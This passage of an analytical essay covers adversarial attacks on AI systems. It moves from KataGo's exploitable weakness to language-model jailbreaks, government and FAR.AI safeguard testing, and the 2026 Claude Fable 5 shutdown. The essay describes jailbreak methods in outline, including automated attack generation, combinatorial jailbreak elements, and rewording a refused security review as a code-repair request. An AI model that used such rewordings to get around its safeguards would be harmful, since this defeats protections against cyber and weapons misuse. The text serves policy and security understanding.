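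That omission makes the transformer look like the best defense, when it was the easiest of the three to beat at the same level of search. Its 78 percent comes from a test with 65,536 visits, while the rates of 91 and 81 percent match tests with only 512. At 65,536 visits, both versions of KataGo lost fewer than half of their games.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

The 2022 paper's title said that adversarial policies beat "Professional-Level" Go programs. Wang and colleagues changed this to "Superhuman" after they learned to beat KataGo when it searched deeply. Finding a more serious flaw in KataGo therefore led them to describe it as more capable.

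Gleave told a reporter that by July 2024 he had "definitely wrestled with" whether the word "superhuman" still made sense, and that his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu told the same reporter that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Neither was claiming that KataGo had become worse at ordinary Go.

Many Go players never saw a reason to stop calling Go programs superhuman. In *go lives*, Lantz asked the American Go teacher Nate Morse about Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match with KataGo, which Shin won with a two-stone head start. Morse valued that head start at about 18 points and called KataGo "100% superhuman". He said that Fine Art, another Go program, gives professionals the same head start in casual online games and still wins about 90 percent of them.

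Morse thought Shin was better at calculating sequences of moves throughout the match, while KataGo was much better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. The ring exploit makes KataGo misjudge a position, so the program fails at the skill where Morse thinks it has its biggest advantage over people.

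## Jailbreaks of language models, and how critics and officials read them

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within days users were posting jailbreaks that got it to write slurs or explain how to hotwire a car. Finding KataGo's weakness, by comparison, had taken a research team and a lot of computing power. The jailbreaks gave people almost no new capability, since anyone could find similar material elsewhere. People argued about what it meant that OpenAI had tried to prevent these answers and failed.

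### ChatGPT's first weeks

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in the title of a December 2022 post that it was perhaps "a bad thing" that the leading AI companies "cannot control their AIs". He thought the jailbroken answers themselves hardly mattered. OpenAI had relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The company badly wanted this to work, but users got around it almost at once. Alexander would have worried less about a chatbot if the companies had a better method ready for much smarter systems, but he wrote that people in the field freely admitted the companies didn't.

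He was treating jailbreaks as evidence about the whole field. They were good evidence that its main training method was unreliable, since OpenAI had clearly tried to prevent them. They were weaker evidence that an AI system might act against everyone's wishes. OpenAI had lost control over how people used ChatGPT, but a jailbroken ChatGPT was still doing what its user asked rather than pursuing aims of its own.

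Readers who commented on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, worried about both problems. One wrote that killing large numbers of people was already "depressingly easy" and that terrorists had mostly failed to do it because they weren't very bright. This reader thought a helpful tool in the hands of an idiot would be dangerous enough without killer robots. Another thought developers were avoiding AI systems with their own goals because they couldn't control them precisely, and expected developers to stop holding back within ten years.

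### An automated attack in 2023

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described a program that produced jailbreaks automatically. The program developed them using only open-weight models, but many also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT.

Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told the New York Times that there was "no obvious solution". Somesh Jha, a specialist in AI security, called the paper a "game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its safeguards. The computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama told Wired he wasn't surprised that language models had such weaknesses, since other machine-learning systems have them too. But he was very surprised that the attacks worked so well on closed models. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton thought it was too late to keep AI capabilities away from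 bad actors. He hoped researchers would put less effort into making models refuse and more into protecting likely targets, such as social networks.

Companies could once hope to patch each jailbreak after somebody posted it, but that hope made little sense when a program could produce as many as an attacker wanted. The automated attacks also made it harder to blame one careless developer, although they worked on only about 2 percent of requests to Anthropic's Claude, so companies' models already differed in how vulnerable they were.

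### What the British tests found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has tested safeguards more often than any other public agency. In May 2024 it announced that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards the institute had tried to break. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

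The same document contains the best-known evidence of improvement. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to do the same with a model released six months later. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

This comparison involves only two models, and the testers broke the first with a public jailbreak they already knew about. Much of the difference could come from one developer leaving a known flaw unfixed. The institute also chose an area that developers defend heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. He called attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the attackers as well as the model, and Davies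 said that his team's methods had improved along with the defenses. If so, the rise in hours understates how much the best safeguards improved.

Davies recalled that when he started, people thought smarter models might understand when someone was trying to trick them. The institute found little sign of this. In a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. Gleave had drawn a similar lesson from Go, where making a program stronger improved its robustness less than he had expected.

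The institute thus treated a jailbreak mainly as evidence about the developer. It noted that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. It didn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, and other developers will eventually release equally capable models without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

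In spring 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

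### Washington's verdict on DeepSeek

The US government drew a more pointed conclusion from its own tests. In September 2025, a center within NIST published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions from a third party as agents built on the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

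A gap of 94 to 8 is strong evidence that DeepSeek had done much less to protect its models, but poor evidence about foreign AI in general. *Illusory Safety* had reported in February 2025 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared a serious weakness with DeepSeek's when outsiders could retrain them, and two American models did badly in the July 2026 tests described below.

Lutnick's two points, that a model is less capable and that it is easier to hijack, both give a business reason to avoid it. But for someone worried about weapons, the first point partly offsets the second, because a jailbreak matters less if the model is weak.

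In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts judged that attacks on safeguards had become harder but still worked. They treated this as a limit of the field's current methods and didn't single out any company or country. They recommended using several layers of protection so that an attack wouldn't succeed just because one layer failed. They considered open-weight models a separate problem, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

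### A model that refused everything until someone pushed

In May 2026, FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the KataGo attacks, tested DeepSeek's newest open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three kinds of jailbreak that took little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area.

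Preparing the three jailbreaks took about 15 minutes, 45 minutes and two and a half hours. Someone had written the quickest one for an earlier DeepSeek model and shared it on social media, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Anyone who had tested V4-Pro only with direct requests would have rated its safeguards as perfect, yet its worst-case performance at refusing was about as bad as it could be. This gap between typical and worst-case performance is even starker than KataGo's, because the jailbreak required no search for a new weakness.

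Struppek and colleagues correctly stressed that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But they ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked a publicly known jailbreak. The old jailbreak's success there is evidence about how hard DeepSeek tried to block it, and nobody could patch the downloaded copies even if the company tried much harder.

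How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute found that V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, CBS News had covered the concern in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

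### The July 2026 leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI next compared four leading closed models under the same conditions. The team collected 67 common elements of jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, public code and online communities, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 random combinations, to represent an attacker with no particular expertise, and 500 that an experienced tester put together.

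The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the combinations in stages. Within an area, a combination had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 54 of all 72 requests in that area.

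| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The tests took place in mid-July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned from a shutdown. The US government had imposed the shutdown over a jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

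FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), somewhat overstates the result for Grok. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every area. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one. Cyber was the cheapest area, at $24.

These prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are good for comparing models, but they don't measure a criminal's actual costs. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant enough to be useful, but not whether they were correct or how much they would add to what an attacker could already do. A high count therefore shows that a model's safeguards are weak, but not how much harm would follow.

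Even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working ones could be as high as about 0.3 percent, or roughly 300,000 jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, but they came from one person. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, and such attacks are often more powerful.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the British institute had developed one in only six hours that spring. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the flaw in between, or the institute's experts may have found something that a fixed set of common attacks would miss. Either way, a model can pass the leaderboard's test even though skilled attackers have found, or could find, a way around its safeguards.

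FAR.AI wrote that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", because every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other companies already block. The results support this for common attacks, since two companies stopped all of them. A newer model from the same company isn't necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that the expert's combinations had found in Grok 4.3, but in every other area it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

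The conclusion was that the field is only as safe as its weakest leading model, because an attacker who meets a refusal can try another company's model. That is a good reason to worry about Grok even if most people use ChatGPT. Stronger safeguards are still useful, because some attackers will give up or attract attention while trying other models. Strong protection also matters a great deal when the best-protected model can do something the others can't.

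In 2024, Gleave doubted that anyone would fix jailbreaks in ChatGPT soon. Two years later, his own organization couldn't break OpenAI's best model with common attacks. Developers had made much of this progress by adding separate filters. His pessimism has been more accurate about expert attackers. Davies said in December 2025 that the field was "a long way from cracking it".

### Results since then

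Later tests have also found that safeguards are uneven across models. Gray Swan, whose founders include Zou and Kolter, publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7 and 6.2 percent. In a public contest that month with 24 models, the rate ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

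An attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly, even when the success rate is only 2.9 percent. If each attempt were independent, 24 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. The same chance would take six attempts at 11.4 percent and about 231 at 0.3 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and a company may notice someone who keeps trying. These rates also can't show whether Google or OpenAI has improved since July, because one success isn't a universal jailbreak.

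All of these tests reward refusing, so a model that refused every request would come first on FAR.AI's leaderboard even though it would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces an index that tries to address this by testing each kind of harm with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A model gets a high score only if it answers the harmless ones. The index tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without added filters, as a determined attacker would.

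Meanwhile, the models behind the safeguards have become much more capable. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5 in the spring, no model had completed its seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on December 2 that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built. Jailbreaking either model could unlock far more capability than jailbreaking GPT-5.5, even if the newer models are harder to jailbreak.

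### Failure, progress or a minor problem

Some critics see the persistence of jailbreaks as a sign that safety research has failed. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the broad case. It quotes a 2023 statement in which OpenAI researchers wrote that they had no way to steer a potentially superintelligent AI, because their methods relied on people being able to supervise it. Jailbreaks fit that argument in one respect, because companies with strong commercial reasons to control their products have worked on the problem for four years, and the British institute had still jailbroken every model it tried as of December 2025.

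Jailbreaks are only indirect evidence about superintelligence. People who jailbreak a model can check whether its answer is harmful, whereas MIRI worries about systems whose work nobody can check. Better filters would do little to solve that problem, and jailbreaks that get past current filters don't show that it is unsolvable.

The British government read the institute's findings as a sign of progress. Its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable but said "huge strides" were being made. Computer Weekly repeated the phrase and pointed to the rise from minutes to hours in the time needed to find a jailbreak. But BABL AI, an auditing company, covered the same findings under the headline *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

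Both accounts can be accurate because the government and BABL AI made different comparisons. The government compared safeguards with earlier safeguards, and the best ones had clearly improved. BABL AI compared them with what the models could do. The second comparison is more useful for estimating danger, but it is much harder to make because there is no common scale for the hours an attack takes and the harm it allows if it succeeds. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a severity scale that is an early attempt to combine some of these factors. The evidence supports the claim that a few companies have made real progress against some kinds of misuse, but not that the overall danger has fallen.

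The remaining view is that jailbreaks never mattered much because the models could provide little dangerous help. This was largely right for early models. In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, reported an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack. Teams with a language model and the internet produced plans that were not measurably more workable than those of teams with only the internet.

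That result didn't last as models improved. By late 2025, the British institute had found that people without a scientific background who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 percent of the model group would have. Producing a weapon would still take much more than a written procedure.

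Early research showing that jailbreaks made a model's answers worse was also somewhat reassuring. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, and V4-Pro's nearly unchanged scores are consistent with this. Timm and colleagues also list real cases in which lone attackers, a terrorist group and state hackers used AI models, though these don't show that a jailbreak was necessary every time.

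V4-Pro also reduces how much attackers gain by jailbreaking other models, because it has been available since the spring of 2026 as an open-weight model that anyone can jailbreak in about 15 minutes. For cyberattacks, jailbreaking a better-protected model therefore adds only what that model can do beyond V4-Pro. In the British institute's tests, that difference was about four to seven months of progress.

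## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Friday night nobody could use it, because the US government had imposed export controls on it over a jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic and the officials had seen the same test results, but Anthropic thought they showed a trivial gap in the safeguards, while the officials considered them evidence of a threat to national security.

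### A dangerous model with safeguards added

Fable 5 belonged to a family of models called Mythos. When Anthropic announced the first of them in April, it gave access only to selected companies, because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the companies used it to repair flaws in their own software before criminals found them. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

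On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for everyone and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are AI filters that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Anthropic was therefore telling the public that the underlying model was too dangerous to release publicly on its own, but that the safeguards made it safe enough.

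Within days, someone who calls himself Pliny the Liberator made the first claim of a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he hadn't shown one, because a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and meaningfully help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Most people use the word more loosely, and the disagreement over what counts as a jailbreak came up again that week, when the stakes were much higher.

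### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that week and wrote a report about getting past its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has put in at least $13 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about the finding on Thursday, June 11.

Accounts differ on why he did so. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy mentioned it during a call about something else, and that officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the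 whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*). At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Senior officials met on Friday morning and then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials later said they spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and didn't explain what the threat was. Officials also said Amodei was at a wellness retreat that morning and couldn't be reached, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false".

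Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Export rules count giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

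### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic had shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who has advised the government. She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to repair the code instead, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

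Programmers ask for this kind of help every day. But an attacker could learn a program's weaknesses from the repairs, so Fable 5 had in effect given the help it had just refused.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic posted its first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described a demonstration that found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The statement left out that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic added this detail eighteen days later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

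### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main argument was that the jailbreak was narrow. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one thing that its safeguards should block, while a universal jailbreak gets it to help with a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

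Anthropic also argued that this jailbreak was too minor to count as harmful. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, and calls this zone the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, every harmful request scores above 70, and the classifier blocks everything above 40. A trick that lowers scores by 20 points would let through requests that should have scored between 40 and 60, all of which are harmless. A harmful request that should have scored 75 would still score 55 and be blocked. Anthropic had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and thought that Amazon's trick had only let through requests within it.

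This explanation fits the repairs better than it fits the exploit code. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. It classed the repair of simple flaws as a benign use and exploit development as a high-risk use that the classifiers should block. By that standard, it seems the classifiers should have blocked at least one of the answers in the report, even if the exploit was an easy one.

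Anthropic's best evidence was that other models could do the same things. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named in its test of the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, jailbreaking Fable 5 in this way added almost no capability for the tasks in the report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others could easily repeat them, and a group of security professionals soon wrote that several other models could do the same work.

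Finally, Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today, and that it had said so publicly when it released Fable 5. The British institute's record supports this, since by December 2025 it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tried. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies. That would follow if the government applied the rule to every model, but officials had a much smaller group in mind.

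### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defense of the decision. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He complained that Anthropic had always told others to put safety first but had now "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Sacks wrote that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly and thought the problem should be easy to resolve.

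Other officials also talked about Anthropic's attitude as much as about the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's response had damaged the government's trust in it. One official told Politico that they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof".

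In response to the point about weaker models, an administration official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set. Taken literally, this doesn't address Anthropic's argument, because if GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws, an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak Fable 5 to find them.

But the shutdown makes more sense as a response to worry about what else the jailbreak might unlock. The researchers had used code with known or planted flaws, some of them easy enough for much weaker models to find. Such a test can show that Fable 5 will search code for flaws when the request is worded innocently, but not how far it would go with harder code, where it might find flaws that no other model could. Anthropic wrote that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it described covered only the flaws in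 the report. This gap would hardly matter for an ordinary model, but Anthropic had said that this model's hacking skills were too dangerous for the public, so the risk depended on whether the safeguards would hold when someone tried the same approach on a more valuable target.

How worried someone should have been also depends on what they expected before the test. Suppose an official thought there was a 10 percent chance that Fable 5's safeguards were weak enough for a universal jailbreak to appear soon. If the safeguards were weak, testers would have, say, a 95 percent chance of finding some bypass in the first few days. If the official also believed Anthropic's warning that even strong safeguards have small gaps, they might put the chance of finding a bypass in strong safeguards at 60 percent. After the Amazon report, the official should put the chance that the safeguards were weak at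 about 15 percent. But if the official had understood Anthropic to mean that strong safeguards would almost never fail, and had put the chance of finding a bypass in them at 10 percent, the chance that the safeguards were weak would be about 51 percent.

Both officials would have reasoned correctly from the same report. Politico wrote that Anthropic had assured the government the model was safe, and that officials developed "fresh doubts" soon after its release. Anthropic had also said publicly that jailbreaks would happen. The jailbreak could easily alarm people who remembered the assurance, even though people who remembered the warning had expected it.

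Officials could also argue that a pause does less harm than a mistake, because they could lift a restriction after two weeks but nobody could undo an attack on a bank or a power grid. The pause still did some harm, because defenders were using the model too. The British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it was shut down.

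### Why Mythos 5 went too

The jailbreak doesn't explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and only approved partners could use it, so officials learned nothing new about it from the jailbreak.

Officials had other worries about Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, who draw partly on the Washington Post, the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut the company off once the government asked. Some reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5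 came out.

Albergotti's source said that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It's unclear how the White House came to suspect this. Anthropic said that officials never raised the suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

Controls on foreign access make sense as a response to these worries, but not to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well. The Amazon report probably triggered a step that some officials already wanted, and much of their concern about Mythos must have come from other evidence.

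### What security experts thought

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. The company had accepted that the Amazon researchers found some kind of bypass, but Moussouris thought they hadn't bypassed anything, because defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She called this work "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She also thought that removing the behavior would make the model worse at repairing code, and that foreign and open-weight models out of reach of US controls would match Fable and Mythos within months.

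Her opinion matters because she had read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. But Anthropic had chosen her to review it. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which about 100 security professionals had signed by June 15. The signers asked the government to lift the controls, base any future ones on scientific tests, and give companies time to fix what the tests find. They wrote that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year", and that the Mythos models were good at this but "not uniquely good". They argued that Fable 5's superhuman skills did not make it a special danger, because other models had them too.

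That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description, two weeks later, of Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both claims could be true if other models can handle ordinary security audits and only Mythos can manage the hardest attacks. In that case the letter is a good answer to the Amazon report, which involved ordinary work, but a weaker answer to fears about what a more serious jailbreak would allow. Most of the signers hadn't read the report. Moussouris presented this as a sign of how strongly they felt, but it means the number of signers adds little evidence about what the report contained.

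The security writer Bruce Schneier was less forgiving in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026). He noted that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version of Mythos, with guardrails against creating cyberattacks, and that someone had bypassed those guardrails "within days". That is true if any unwanted answer counts as a bypass, but it doesn't establish how much of the protection was gone, which Anthropic and the government were arguing about.

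### Was it political?

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been fighting for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would favor it. Then the Pentagon asked for a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that label. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

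Some observers therefore suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities.

An unnamed source's remark to Axios, reported by Kahn, makes that denial harder to accept in full. The source said Anthropic had annoyed the White House by asking Moussouris to review the report, because officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". It hadn't helped that Chris Krebs, whom Trump fired in 2020 after he contradicted claims of election fraud, had vouched for her analysis. Her politics have no bearing on whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, so if officials discounted her analysis because of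 them, they were ignoring the best independent evidence they had.

Other facts suggest that the shutdown wasn't simply revenge. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and several other companies called as well. The NSA had its own reasons for wanting controls. And the administration lifted them in less than three weeks, once Anthropic had blocked the technique and agreed to conditions. The earlier fights probably made officials less willing to believe Amodei when he said the jailbreak was minor, which would have mattered a great deal on a Friday afternoon when they had little else to go on. But there isn't good evidence that they would have left alone another company with the same model.

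### What the public thought

The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the dispute on June 18 and 19, while both models were still offline. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 30 percent trusted the government more to decide whether the model was safe and 14 percent trusted Anthropic more. The other 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation. About half the respondents had never heard of Claude.

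Among people who picked a side, about two in three trusted the government more than Anthropic. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Republicans favored the government most strongly, by 38 to 9 percent, but Democrats also favored it. When the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans thought the government should have the final say. In the whole sample, 49 percent thought so, while 15 percent preferred the companies. 81 percent wanted the government to be able to block the release of an AI system that poses a risk.

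These answers don't show that respondents approved of the shutdown, because a person can want the government to have this power and still think it used the power badly. Anthropic, for example, wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, and that this order hadn't followed one. The survey also didn't ask whether the jailbreak had changed respondents' opinions of what Fable 5 could do or how dangerous it was.

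A survey about the Pentagon dispute four months earlier had the opposite result. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 47 percent of 1,976 adults considered it government overreach to penalize Anthropic, while 29 percent thought it necessary for national security. People may trust a company more when it refuses to let its model be used as a weapon than when it vouches for its own product. The two surveys' questions were too different to show that anyone had changed their mind.

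### The return, and what the fix cost

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that first weekend. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no company could honestly have promised. Gadget Review, citing the Washington Examiner, gives a more practical version of the White House's position, in which Anthropic should test its own models and patch and report the jailbreaks it finds, because the government couldn't keep a permanent team looking for them in every commercial model.

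On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to Enterprise AI World, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models.

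Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and she was at least partly right. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder noted that users had already found the model too restrictive when it was first available.

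Anthropic's post gave no figure for the extra false alarms, but even a small increase could affect many people. Suppose attackers use the technique in 100 of every million coding requests. The new classifier would stop at least 99 of them. If it also blocked an extra 1 percent of the harmless requests, that would add about 10,000 false alarms.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify all the same flaws. For the exact tasks in the report, the fix may do little more than change which model answers. It is more useful against the possibility officials were worried about, because someone who tries the same wording on much harder code now gets the weaker model.

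Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the old safeguards, that supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was a small gap in a good defense. But this account of their view comes from Anthropic, which published it on the day it settled its dispute with the government.

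### A scale for jailbreaks

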